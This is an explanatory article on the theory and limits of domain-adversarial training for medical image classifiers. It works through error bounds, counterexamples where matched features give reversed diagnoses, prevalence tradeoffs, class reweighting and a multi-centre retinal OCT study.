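The subscript HΔH means that the distance is taken over disagreements between pairs of classifiers in H, because step 2 is about disagreements. Suppose h is wrong on 5% of source images, h* is wrong on 2% of the images in each domain, and the rate at which any two classifiers in H disagree differs by at most 10 percentage points between the domains. Then h and h* disagree on at most 7% of source images and 17% of target images, so h is wrong on at most 19% of target images.

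Estimating the distance from m unlabelled images per domain adds a sampling term:

4 √((2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

V is the VC dimension of the family, the largest number of points its classifiers can label in every possible way, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Estimating the source error from a finite sample adds a similar term.

The 2006 paper and Ganin and colleagues state the bound with d_H instead of ½ d_HΔH. Step 2 then works only if, for any two members of H, the family also contains the function that marks where they disagree.

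### What training can lower

Training on the task loss lowers the source error, and the reversed gradient changes the features to raise the domain classifier's error. Raising that error lowers the distance in the bound only if the domain classifier is expressive enough.

Suppose an image has a single feature and the task predictor is a cut-off on it. Half of the source patients are healthy and have the value 0, the other half are sick and have the value 4, and every target patient has the value 2. Cut-offs at 1 and 3 both classify the source patients perfectly but disagree on every target patient, so d_HΔH is 2. A domain classifier that is also a single cut-off has an error of at least 25%, which gives a distance of at most 1. To measure the full distance of 2, the classifier would have to label values between 1 and 3 as target and all others as source.

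Ganin and Lempitsky therefore require a family of domain classifiers that can represent where any two possible task predictors disagree. They suggest placing two copies of the task predictor side by side, followed by a small network that can learn whether their outputs differ. With such a family, the best domain classifier gives an upper bound on d_HΔH. The guarantee requires this best classifier, but in adversarial training the classifier is usually several steps behind the features.

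Hiding the domain is worth little if the task suffers. In the 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues trained a program to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and applied it to biomedical abstracts. They compared three sets of features:

| Features | Training loss on source | Estimated distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 3 million | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
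| 200 random combinations of them | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| 200 combinations learned from unlabelled text of both kinds | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The random combinations hid the domain almost as well as the learned ones, but they also lost much of the grammatical information, and the target error more than doubled.

### What training cannot measure

Computing β requires labels from the target domain, which are not available in unsupervised adaptation, so developers assume that β is small. This assumption is often reasonable for the images themselves, since a good radiologist can read X-rays from both hospitals. If β is large, no classifier in the family does well on both domains, and training on the source cannot produce a good target classifier.

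However, the β that matters is the one for the features, because the 2006 theorem assumes a fixed way of turning images into features, and domain-adversarial training keeps changing the features. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, note that β can be small for the images but large for the learned features, and that nothing in the training objective prevents this. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), even a distance of zero may not be enough for adaptation to succeed. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) demonstrates this weakness with a counterexample and gives a lower bound on the error, both covered in the next section.

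### Why the bound is loose

Most of the trouble comes from the sampling term. A linear classifier on 100 features has a VC dimension of 101. With δ at 5%, the term comes to this:

| Unlabelled images per domain | Sampling term |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.96 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.22 |

With 1,000 images per hospital, the bound guarantees nothing because it is at least 1, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. Even with a million images, the bound adds an allowance of 22 percentage points to the source error, the distance and β.

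The term is much larger for deep networks if the same images were used to train the features, because the relevant family then includes the whole network, not only its last layer. For a VC dimension of one million and 1,000 images, the term is about 493. Sicilia and colleagues accept that the VC dimension dominates any bound of this kind for neural networks. More generally, Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that such bounds can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly.

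The distance term is also pessimistic because it allows for the worst pair of classifiers in the family. In the word-labelling experiment, the original features had a distance of 1.796, which put the 2006 bound above 100% error, while the actual error was 25.3%.

Other kinds of bound can give usable numbers. *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) notes that clinical samples are often small and that most classical bounds for deep networks give no useful limit on error when computed. It uses PAC-Bayesian bounds, which apply to networks with partly random parameters and can guarantee an error rate below 100%. In their standard form, these bounds cover new cases from the training distribution, so they would not guarantee a model's performance at a new hospital.

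The theory is therefore a guide to what might help. A smaller distance lowers the upper bound on the target error, but the error itself can still rise or fall below that bound. So the harm that Ciga and colleagues saw on handwritten digits does not contradict the theory.

### When the new hospital has supplied no images

In domain generalisation, the distance to the target is unknown, and the domain classifier can only compare the training hospitals with each other. The original bound contains no such comparison, so it does not justify aligning the hospitals. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) provides a justification.

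Their argument uses mixtures of the training domains, for example a distribution that draws 60% of its images from hospital A and 40% from hospital B. They prove that two such mixtures are never further apart than the two most different training domains. The error at a new site is then at most the sum of:

- a weighted average of the errors at the training sites;
- γ, the distance from the new site to the nearest mixture;
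- ρ, the largest distance between any two training sites;
- the average difference between the labelling rules of the nearest mixture and the new site.

Training can lower the first and third terms. The second and fourth are small only if the new site's images resemble some mixture of the training images and the same image would get the same diagnosis there as at the training sites. Albuquerque and colleagues argue that some such assumption is unavoidable, because for any fixed classifier one can construct a domain on which it fails. They advise collecting data from more varied sources, which makes a new site more likely to resemble a mixture of them.

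Mixtures are a narrow category. A hospital that uses two of the training scanners may be a mixture, but one with a new scanner of intermediate brightness is not. Sicilia and colleagues give a one-dimensional example. Suppose brightness is spread evenly from 0 to 2 at one training site, from 2 to 4 at a second and from 1 to 3 at a new site. No mixture of the first two matches the third. They extend the result to any distribution within distance ρ of every training site. Here ρ is 2 and the new site is at distance 1 from each training site, so the extended result covers it.

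In this extension, the error bound includes half of ρ, so a ρ of 2 adds 100 percentage points to the permitted error, and training has to reduce ρ. But reducing ρ also shrinks the region of distributions that the bound covers. If the features of the training hospitals became identical, the region would contain only distributions that the classifiers could not tell apart from them. The bound would then not cover a new hospital whose features still looked different.

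Whether that happens depends on what the same feature extractor does to the new hospital's images. Albuquerque and colleagues tested this on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They held out one style at a time, and in most cases aligning the other three also brought the held-out style closer to them. This is encouraging, but results on four styles of picture are weak evidence about scanners.

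The gains in accuracy were modest. On PACS, their method averaged about 73.5%, against 71.6% for plain training, but they had used the held-out style to choose when to stop training. When they chose by accuracy on the training styles, their method fell to 65.6%. In a test closer to medicine, the task was to recognise which of three emotional states a person was in from brain-wave recordings, with none of that person's recordings used in training. When they chose the model without that person's data, their method reached 55.8%, against 52.0% for plain training.

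Sicilia and colleagues tried to keep the training domains varied while aligning them. They altered half of the training images in small steps so that the domain classifier could recognise their domain more easily. On PACS, average accuracy was 78.7% with plain training, 80.8% with ordinary domain-adversarial training and 81.7% with their method. On a benchmark with 65 kinds of object, the figures were 65.3%, 65.6% and 65.8%. The order of the results fits their theory, but the differences are small for averages of three runs.

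*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) builds on the mixture result by defining the mixtures over images and labels together, so that a mixture also determines how common each class is.

### Bounds that developers can compute

Some later bounds replace β with a direct measure of concept shift, meaning that the same image would get different labels in the two domains. Covariate shift means that the images themselves differ. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, found that earlier measures of concept shift can be undefined. If a new scanner produces images unlike any from the source hospital, the source data contain no information about how that hospital would have labelled them, so the measure has no definite value and can't be estimated.

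Their solution is to compare neighbours. They use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one cloud of points onto another, to pair source images with nearby target images. The average distance between paired images, plus a small technical correction, measures covariate shift, and the average difference between their labels measures concept shift. The revised version, Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, gives the bound as

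target error ≤ source error + a × covariate shift + b × concept shift

where a and b depend on how sharply the predictor's output and the loss can change. Neither β nor the VC dimension appears. Since a is hard to work out for a whole deep network, they apply the bound to the features and treat only the final linear layer as the predictor.

The distance between two samples of images is hard to estimate when each image is a point with 2,048 coordinates, because even samples from the same scanner look far apart. To correct for this, Chen and Xia split each domain's sample in half, measure the distance between the halves and subtract it from the estimated distance between domains. Label noise is harder to remove, because if doctors disagree about identical images, the estimate includes some of that disagreement as concept shift.

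They tested the bound in three settings:

- In predicting the stability of enzymes, it stayed just above the actual error across 120 enzyme families. Most of the error came from concept shift, which aligning features cannot repair.
- On coloured handwritten digits, it followed the error closely. Two methods that match feature statistics without an adversary had lower bounds and lower errors than plain training.
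- On PACS, the bound was much too high, but it rose and fell with the error within each training run.

None of the three uses medical images. Estimating concept shift also requires labelled target images, and a hospital that has those can measure the model's error directly. The bound also separates the causes of that error, which could help a developer decide whether to align the features or collect new labels.

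## Why matching features can still give wrong diagnoses

Training can reduce both the source error and the distance between the domains to zero while β, the lowest combined error that one classifier can achieve on both domains, grows undetected. The model then fails on target images even though every metric the developers can monitor looks ideal.

### A perfect match with the labels reversed

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* gives an example in which each image is a single number x. Source values are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and a patient is sick if x is above −½. Target values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and a patient is sick if x is below 1½. Calling a patient sick if x is between −½ and 1½ is correct for every source and target patient, so β is 0 for the original images.

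Now let the feature extractor add 1 to every source value and subtract 1 from every target value. Both domains then lie evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can beat guessing. But the sick source patients are in the upper half of that range and the sick target patients are in the lower half:

| Patient | x | Feature | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.8 | 0.2 | Healthy |
| Source | −0.2 | 0.8 | Sick |
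| Target | 1.2 | 0.2 | Sick |
| Target | 1.8 | 0.8 | Healthy |

For any given feature, a classifier's output is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its source and target errors always sum to 1. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the source is therefore wrong about every target patient. The feature extractor has raised β, the lowest combined error that any classifier can achieve on the two domains, from 0 to 1.

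A better feature extractor maps each target value x to 2 − x instead of x − 1. The domains still match perfectly, and the sick patients from both are in the upper half. Both extractors allow zero source error and make the domains indistinguishable, so the training objective has the same value for both.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) give a similar example in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, with two measurements per image. In medical terms, suppose a is a scanner artefact and b is a sign of disease, both between −1 and 1, and a patient is sick when b is above 0. The two measurements always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Each measurement alone has the same distribution in both domains, so a feature extractor can hide the domain by keeping only a or only b. If it keeps b, the predictor can be right in both domains.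 If it keeps a, the rule "sick if a is below 0" is right for every source patient and wrong for every target patient. Johansson and colleagues point out that nothing in the labelled source data or the unlabelled target data distinguishes the two outcomes.

In both examples, no target image resembles any source image. Where the domains overlap, the source labels also constrain how the model classifies similar target images. But images from different hospitals may overlap very little. Zech and colleagues' network could tell two hospitals' chest X-rays apart almost without error, so very few X-rays from one could have been mistaken for X-rays from the other.

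### Information lost with the domain

Johansson and colleagues also prove that a feature extractor never increases the distance between the domains and never lowers β.

Suppose images come in two types. At every hospital, 90% of patients with a type A image are sick and 10% of patients with a type B image are. Type A makes up 80% of source images and 20% of target images, so the type helps predict the domain, and adversarial training may lead the extractor to give both types the same feature. Because 74% of source patients are sick, a model trained on the source then classifies every patient as sick. It is right about 74% of source patients but only 26% of target patients. If the features had still distinguished the two types, the model would have been right about 90% of patients in both domains.

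In this example, the diagnosis depended on the image in the same way at both hospitals. It depended on the feature differently, because each hospital had a different mixture of images with the same feature value. The assumption that the same image gets the same diagnosis everywhere carries over to the features in general only if the extractor is invertible, meaning that the image can be reconstructed from its features.

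Johansson and colleagues conclude that requiring identical feature distributions is too strict, because a predictor only needs labelled source examples wherever target features occur, even if the proportions differ. They propose a distance that is 0 whenever the source covers the target. In one of their illustrations, a standard distance measure was larger for a pair of domains with complete coverage than for a pair with a serious gap. Minimising that measure would therefore penalise the pair that needs no correction more heavily. In their examples with partial overlap and different class rates, training on the source labels alone often beat matching the features.

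### When disease is more common at one hospital

In the examples so far, a better feature extractor existed, but when disease rates differ between hospitals, no extractor that matches the features exactly can avoid large errors.

Suppose 5% of patients at a screening site have the disease, compared with 50% at a referral site. The task predictor uses only the features, so if the features have the same distribution at both sites, it flags the same share r of patients as sick at both.

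1. At a site with disease rate π, the flagged share r equals π, minus the sick patients that the model misses, plus the healthy patients that it flags (both as shares of all patients).
2. So the false alarms and the missed cases differ by |r − π|. The error is their sum, which cannot be smaller than their difference, so it is at least |r − π|.
3. Across the two sites, the errors sum to at least |r − 0.05| + |r − 0.50|. Whatever r is, this cannot be less than the gap between the two rates, which is 0.45.

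The choice of r only moves the errors from one site to the other:

| Flagged per 1,000 patients | Minimum errors, screening site | Minimum errors, referral site |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 450 |
| 275 | 225 | 225 |
| 500 | 450 | 0 |

If the screening site supplied the labels and the model is perfect there, it misses at least 450 of every 500 sick patients at the referral site. If the referral site supplied the labels and the model is perfect there, it flags half of the screening patients, and at most one in ten of those is sick. For comparison, a rule that calls everyone healthy has error rates at the two sites that sum to 0.55.

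Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this result for demographic groups instead of hospitals. The result holds for any algorithm and any amount of data. They also note that the average error over all patients can hide a high error rate in one group. If the referral site supplied only 5% of the patients, a model that flags 5% everywhere could have a pooled error of 2.25% and still be wrong about 45% of referral patients. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect predictor is still possible when the two groups must have equal error rates, but not when they must have equal flagged shares.

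The derivation assumes that both sites use the same decision threshold. With its own threshold, the referral site could flag half of its patients and, in principle, diagnose them all correctly. But a score ranked between the top 5% and the top 50% would then mean "sick" at the referral site and "healthy" at the other. Without target labels, the developers would also not know where to set the new threshold.

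### A bound for features that partly match

Real training matches features only approximately. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* covers this case with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much one observation reveals about which of two distributions it came from. It runs from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. Let d_Y be the square root of the divergence between the two domains' labels, and d_Z the same for their features. If d_Y is at least as large as d_Z, then

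source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

For disease rates of 5% and 50%, the divergence between the label distributions is 0.205 bits, and its square root, d_Y, is 0.453. When the features match perfectly, d_Z is 0, so the bound is ½ × 0.205, or about 0.10. That is less than a quarter of the 0.45 from the direct argument.

Two steps in the proof loosen the bound. The first replaces a difference in rates (0.45 here) with a smaller divergence (0.205), so the proof guarantees only that a model with no source errors has a target error of at least 0.205. The second converts a sum of square roots into a sum of errors. For a given sum of square roots, the total error is smallest when the two errors are equal, so the bound has to allow for that case, which halves it to about 0.10.

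The bound also misses the reversed labels in the first example. Half of the patients in each domain are sick there, so the bound is 0, although the errors sum to 1. It does add a result for imperfect matching, including when each domain has its own feature extractor. Parikh and colleagues use a simpler version, in which the errors sum to at least the gap in disease rates minus the difference in the share of patients flagged. If the model flags 20 percentage points more patients at the referral site than at the screening site, the errors still sum to at least 0.25. None of the 2,040 evaluations they plotted fell below this bound.

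Any features that allow a perfect diagnosis at both sites must contain information about the site, because the diagnosis itself does. With equal numbers of patients from each site, someone who knew only the correct diagnoses could guess "referral" for every sick patient and "screening" for every healthy one, and be right 72.5% of the time. So if even the best possible leakage probe scores below 72.5% here, the features have lost diagnostic information, which makes 50% the wrong target.

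### Accuracy that peaks early

The same paper tested its theory on images of digits by training DANN with gradient reversal on four source-target pairs from MNIST, SVHN and USPS, a smaller set of handwritten digits. Digit frequencies differ between the three collections. Target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training images kept rising. A developer without target labels would see only the rising source accuracy and would not know when to stop training.

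Those curves alone are weak evidence that class rates caused the decline, since adversarial training can be unstable for other reasons. The paper's additional experiments provide more direct evidence. One removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from the MNIST source and left the USPS target unchanged. Another kept only zeros and ones in both collections and removed 70% of the source's zeros. The effect was stronger in these experiments, which are averages of five runs. However, they also used more powerful networks, which may explain part of the difference from the first four curves.

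Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, saw the same decline and explained how it happens. Classes that are more common in the target than in the source collapse onto classes for which the reverse is true. In the screening example, 50% of target patients are sick but only 5% of source patients are. To match the domains, the extractor has to give sick patients who make up 45% of the target the features of healthy source patients.

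### When the hospital predicts the disease

Differences in prevalence between training hospitals cause the same problem in domain generalisation. In Zech and colleagues' data, the pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and NIH differed by 33 percentage points. If the features carried no information about which of the two hospitals an image came from, the classifier's error rates at the two hospitals would sum to at least 0.33.

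In the extreme case, every sick patient comes from one hospital and every healthy patient from the other. With matched features, the error rates at the two hospitals then sum to at least 1, which is no better than giving everyone the same diagnosis. The Newfoundland mammography study had part of this problem, since every training image from another collection was abnormal. With data like these, adversarial training removes the signs of disease along with the signs of which hospital an image came from.

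Adversarial training could still pay off if the link between hospital and disease exists only in the training data. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, worked out when this is possible. They studied the removal of patient attributes such as sex or race, but their argument applies equally to hospitals. They divide the contents of an image into signs of disease and signs of the attribute, and define two properties that a removal method should have:

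- It is effective if it removes information about the attribute that plain training would have kept.
- It is harmless if the remaining features are as informative about the label in the test data as the whole image is.

Removing an attribute from a model's features cannot be both effective and harmless when the test data have the same distribution as the training data. The proof assumes that plain training keeps only what helps to predict the label. If removal is effective, plain training must have kept signs of the attribute, so those signs must have helped prediction in the training data beyond what the signs of disease provided. If removal is harmless, the same signs cannot help in the test data, which is impossible when the two distributions are the same.

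The assumption about plain training holds only with unlimited data. Real networks keep plenty of irrelevant detail, so a removal method might discard some of it without losing accuracy. Even so, developers should not expect adversarial training to beat plain training on a test set drawn at random from the training hospitals' images. They need to test it at a site where the link between hospital and label is different.

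### Experiments on medical images

Jones and colleagues tested this on five medical datasets: two of chest X-rays, two of skin images and one of photographs of the retina. Combining each dataset with the patient attributes available for it (sex, age, race or skin type) gave 11 cases. They treated the original data as unbiased and made three biased versions of each training set by altering one group of patients. They removed some of the group's images to change its disease rate, corrupted its images to change how the disease looked, or corrupted its labels. They used five random seeds per setting, for a total of 660 training runs. Some of these runs used a variant that hides the attribute separately within each class.

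When the training and test data had the same distribution, adversarial removal performed worse than plain training or about the same, for both groups in all 11 cases. When only the training data were biased, it sometimes helped the altered group, mainly when the bias was in how images looked and the images strongly revealed the attribute. It gave little benefit when the bias was in disease rates or labels. When images only weakly revealed the attribute, it made accuracy substantially worse for both groups.

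Some medical images reveal a patient's attributes much more strongly than others. Jones and Glocker report that a classifier could predict a patient's sex from retinal photographs with an AUC of only 0.642, but from chest X-rays with an AUC of up to 0.986. They also relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy and trained ordinary classifiers on the altered labels. Accuracy fell significantly only when the attribute was predictable with an AUC above 0.9. A network that can recognise the group can learn a separate, wrong rule for it. Otherwise, the other group's correct labels mostly offset the wrong ones.

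This is somewhat encouraging for domain-adversarial training, because hospitals and scanners are usually very easy to recognise and often differ in how their images look. But the researchers created the biases artificially, and patient groups are only a stand-in for hospitals. They also note that a proper test needs biased training data and an unbiased test set, and that anyone who had an unbiased dataset could simply train on it.

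### Removal can create new bias

Parikh and colleagues studied how matching features affects fairness between groups. They took a large collection of chest X-rays, removed half of the women with the disease so that it was more common among men, and trained models to detect oedema (fluid in the lungs) and an enlarged heart. Some models matched the features of men and women overall. Others matched them separately among sick and healthy patients, which is called class-conditional matching.

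In the table, "flagged" is the gap between men and women in the share of patients flagged, and "error rates" is the gap in sensitivity or false alarms. "Flagged and sick" is the gap in the share of flagged patients who have the disease. "Calibration" is the gap in how far the average predicted risk is from the true rate.

| Task and training | AUC | Flagged | Error rates | Flagged and sick | Calibration |
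|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oedema, plain | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Oedema, matched overall | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Oedema, matched within class | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart, plain | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Enlarged heart, matched overall | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart, matched within class | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

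Matching the overall feature distributions barely lowered AUC and narrowed the gap in error rates. But the predicted risks, which had been almost equally accurate for men and women, became wrong by different amounts, and the gap in how often a positive result was correct roughly doubled. If the groups were hospitals, a score of 30% would correspond to a different actual risk at each one.

The effects were much larger on tables of personal data. On Dutch census records, matching features overall cut the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71 and widened the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31.

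These results come from normalising flows, invertible networks that map both groups onto a common distribution. The researchers chose them because most well-known methods did not really remove the information. Even with flows, a probe could still identify the patient's sex from the oedema model's features with an AUC of 0.62, down from 0.98. The researchers suspect that the methods in earlier studies failed to remove the attribute and helped only by regularising the network, which discourages overfitting. Regularisation could also explain some successes with gradient reversal.

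### Matching within each class

The most direct fix is to match features across domains separately for sick and healthy patients, for example by using one domain classifier for each diagnosis. Neither classifier can then use a difference in disease rates to identify the domain, so a perfect diagnosis is still possible. Parikh and colleagues prove that this match, unlike a match of the overall distributions, still holds when disease rates change, as long as sick patients and healthy patients each look the same as before.

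Within-class matching assumes that patients with the same label are comparable. If one hospital sees patients at a later stage of the disease, as in Jones and Glocker's ultrasound example, the method gives mild cases at one hospital the same features as severe cases at the other. It also needs labels from every domain, so it suits domain generalisation. Developers who have these labels can also sample the same proportion of sick patients from each hospital when they train the domain classifier, as some brain MRI studies do when they match age ranges across scanners.

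In unsupervised adaptation, the target data has no labels, and the usual substitute is the model's own predictions. A conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN) multiplies each feature by each predicted class probability and gives the products to the domain classifier. With 512 features and two classes, there are 1,024 products. If the model confidently predicts one class for a patient, the 512 products for the other class are close to zero, so the domain classifier mostly compares patients with the same predicted diagnosis.

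CDAN does not solve the prevalence problem. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the general lower bound on error also applies to it. The domain classifier's input contains the model's predictions, so if the classifier cannot tell the domains apart, the model must be flagging the same share of patients in both. Wrong predictions on target images also cause CDAN to match those patients with source patients who have a different diagnosis.

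### Reweighting the classes

Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead match the target features to a reweighted source. In the domain loss, they weight each source image by w, its class's rate in the target divided by that class's rate in the source. With the screening site as source and the referral site as target, w is 0.50/0.05 = 10 for sick patients and 0.50/0.95 = 0.53 for healthy ones. The weighted source then has 50% sick patients, like the target, so matching the two no longer conflicts with correct diagnosis.

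The target's disease rate is unknown, but developers can estimate it from the model's predictions. Suppose the model flags 80% of sick and 10% of healthy source patients, and flags 45% of all target patients. If those rates also hold for sick and healthy target patients, the target's disease rate π satisfies 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.45, so π is 0.50. With many classes, the algorithm approximately solves a set of linear equations after each pass through the data, then averages the new weights with the old ones.

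The method assumes generalised label shift, meaning that patients with the same label have the same distribution of features in both domains. If this holds exactly, the source and target errors sum to at most twice the model's error on its worst source class. In the example, that class is sick patients, 20% of whom the model misses, so the sum is at most 0.40. Developers can compute this bound without target labels, but they need target labels to check the assumption.

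A new scanner can easily break the assumption that the model flags sick and healthy patients at the same rates in both hospitals. Suppose the disease rate is 5% at both hospitals and the model flags 80% of sick patients at each, but the target's scanner raises the share of healthy patients flagged from 10% to 20%. The model then flags 23% of target patients, and the calculation gives a disease rate of 18.6%. The resulting weights would count sick source patients nearly four times as heavily as they should when training the domain classifier. Training is supposed to make the assumption true by aligning the features, but the alignment uses these weights, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues state that they are not guaranteed to converge to the true ones.

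In their experiments, the method worked well. They created 100 digit tasks with different class rates in source and target, and reweighting beat ordinary DANN on all of them, by 6.55 percentage points on average. The gain grew with the difference in class rates. They also took standard benchmarks and kept only 30% of the source images from half of the classes, with these accuracies:

| Target task | No adaptation | DANN | Reweighted DANN | Reweighted with true rates |
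|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| Real pictures, from computer-generated ones | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Everyday objects in different styles | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

On the everyday objects, ordinary DANN raised accuracy by only half a percentage point when the class rates differed. Reweighting added between 1.2 and 2.7 points on the original, fairly balanced benchmarks. Almost all of the benefit came from reweighting the domain loss. On the unbalanced digits, with weights based on the true class rates, weighting only the domain loss raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while weighting only the task loss raised it to 84.5%.

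The figures are the best test accuracy each model reached during training. The team chose this measure to be fair to DANN, whose accuracy declines, but a hospital without target labels could not tell when accuracy had peaked. None of the data are medical. The class rates differed because the researchers had removed images at random, which did not change how each class looked. In a real hospital, a different disease rate often comes with different patients, such as the more advanced cases seen at a referral centre.

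Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, relax the requirement further. They allow part of the relationship between features and label to change, and estimate that part from unlabelled target data. So far, they have tested this only on simulations and an optical laboratory device.

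## Retinal scans and heart ultrasound from a new device

Domain-adversarial training should be well suited to a new scanner, because the images look different while the disease and the share of sick patients can stay the same. Tu, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *International Multi-Centre Validation of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested the method on eye scans from four makes of scanner. The scans came from five centres in Britain, Denmark, the United States and South Korea, and from UK Biobank, a large research database of British volunteers.

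The scanners use optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images a cross-section of the retina with light. The task was to recognise foveal hypoplasia, in which the fovea, the part of the retina responsible for sharp central vision, stops developing too early. The condition is rare and few specialists can grade it, so labelling scans from every new device is impractical.

| Device | Origin | Scans | Abnormal |
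|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus, table-mounted | Leicester | 3,037 | 63.0% |
| Leica, handheld | Leicester | 2,041 | 58.6% |
| Topcon, table-mounted | UK Biobank, Denmark | 2,519 | 71.4% |
| Heidelberg, table-mounted | Britain, US, South Korea | 242 | 77.3% |

The patient groups differed in age as well as device. The mean age was 12 in the Leica group, 34 in the Copernicus group and 56 in the Topcon group.

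The team used each of the first three devices in turn as the source and each of the other two as the target, which gives six pairings. For each one, they trained a ResNet-50 network on labelled source scans and unlabelled target scans, with a reversal layer and a three-layer domain classifier. They trained on scans from 80% of the people and tested on scans from the other 20%. They did not use the Heidelberg scans in training. The paper does not give the value of λ or describe a separate tuning set, so readers cannot tell whether the test scans influenced the settings.

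### A baseline that flagged almost every eye

Without adaptation, a network trained on one device and applied to another had a false-positive rate of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.86. With adaptation, the false-positive rate was 0.11 and F1 was 0.97. F1 was fairly high even when the network flagged 95% of healthy eyes because F1 doesn't count the healthy cases that a model gets right, and most of these scans are abnormal.

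The adapted figures match the pairing from Copernicus to Leica, for which Tu and colleagues report an accuracy of 96.06%, a sensitivity of 98.38% and a specificity of 89.11%. Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of abnormal and normal scans, so the abnormal share of the test set is (96.06 − 89.11) / (98.38 − 89.11), or 0.75. Out of 100 scans, a rule that calls every scan abnormal would have 75 true positives, 25 false positives and no false negatives. Its F1 would be 2(75) / (2(75) + 25) = 0.86, the same as the unadapted network's.

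The large improvement in false positives has two possible explanations. The unadapted network may have been unable to tell normal from abnormal eyes on the new device. Or it may still have ranked them well but given all of them higher scores, so that nearly every scan crossed the old threshold. In that case moving the threshold would be enough, as it was for Google's mammography system. The unadapted network's AUC would distinguish these cases, but the paper does not report it.

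An earlier study of retinal disease does report AUC both with and without adaptation. *Domain Adaptation-Based Automated Detection of Retinal Diseases from Optical Coherence Tomography Images* (2023) compared two networks with the same feature extractor and classifier. One trained only on labelled scans from the source facility, while the other also trained on unlabelled scans from a second facility, with a "domain critic" in the role of the domain classifier. On 3,058 scans of 163 people from the second facility, the AUC was 0.912 without the critic and 0.989 with it. AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so adaptation improved how well the network separated diseased from healthy eyes in that study.

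A stronger form of plain training might also have narrowed the gap in the foveal study. Tu and colleagues cropped and flipped their training images but did not vary brightness or contrast, which differ between OCT devices. Nishad (2023), in *A machine learning solution to predict foveal development and visual prognosis*, a thesis from the same collaboration, did vary them, on what appear to be the same Leicester scans. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-50 in the thesis, with no domain classifier:

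| Labelled training scans | Tested on Copernicus | Tested on Leica |
|---|---|---|
| Copernicus | 97.35% | 93.08% |
| Leica | 24.42% | 99.26% |
| Both | 97.68% | 98.28% |

From Copernicus to Leica, plain training reached 93.08%, only three points below the adapted network's 96.06%. From Leica to Copernicus, plain training failed completely, while the adapted network reached about 87%. Adaptation may therefore help much more in the second direction, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two projects split and prepared the scans differently. Nishad also describes fine-tuning the Copernicus network on Leica scans, and if the 93.08% includes that step, it is not a fair baseline.

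### Six pairings and a fourth make of scanner

The table gives results for all six adapted networks. The last column is their AUC on the 242 Heidelberg scans, which came from a manufacturer whose scans none of the networks had been trained on.

| Labels from | Adapted to | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC, Heidelberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus | Leica | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.966 |
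| Copernicus | Topcon | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.976 |
| Leica | Copernicus | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.972 |
| Leica | Topcon | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.954 |
| Topcon | Copernicus | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.871 |
| Topcon | Leica | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.793 |

The first row lists a specificity of 93%, but the paper's text gives 89%. The false-positive rate of 0.11 in the headline comparison matches the text, while the table implies 0.07. The difference doesn't affect the main result, but it shows that the figures can't be fully trusted to the second decimal place. A bigger problem is that the paper gives one set of unadapted figures without naming the pairing, so readers can't tell how much adaptation helped in at least five of the six rows.

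Networks trained with labeled images from the handheld Leica device did worst on their target devices. Tu and colleagues attributed this to the Leica's noisier images. The Leica dataset also covers 174 people, compared with 620 for the Copernicus, so the size of the source dataset may matter as much as its image quality.

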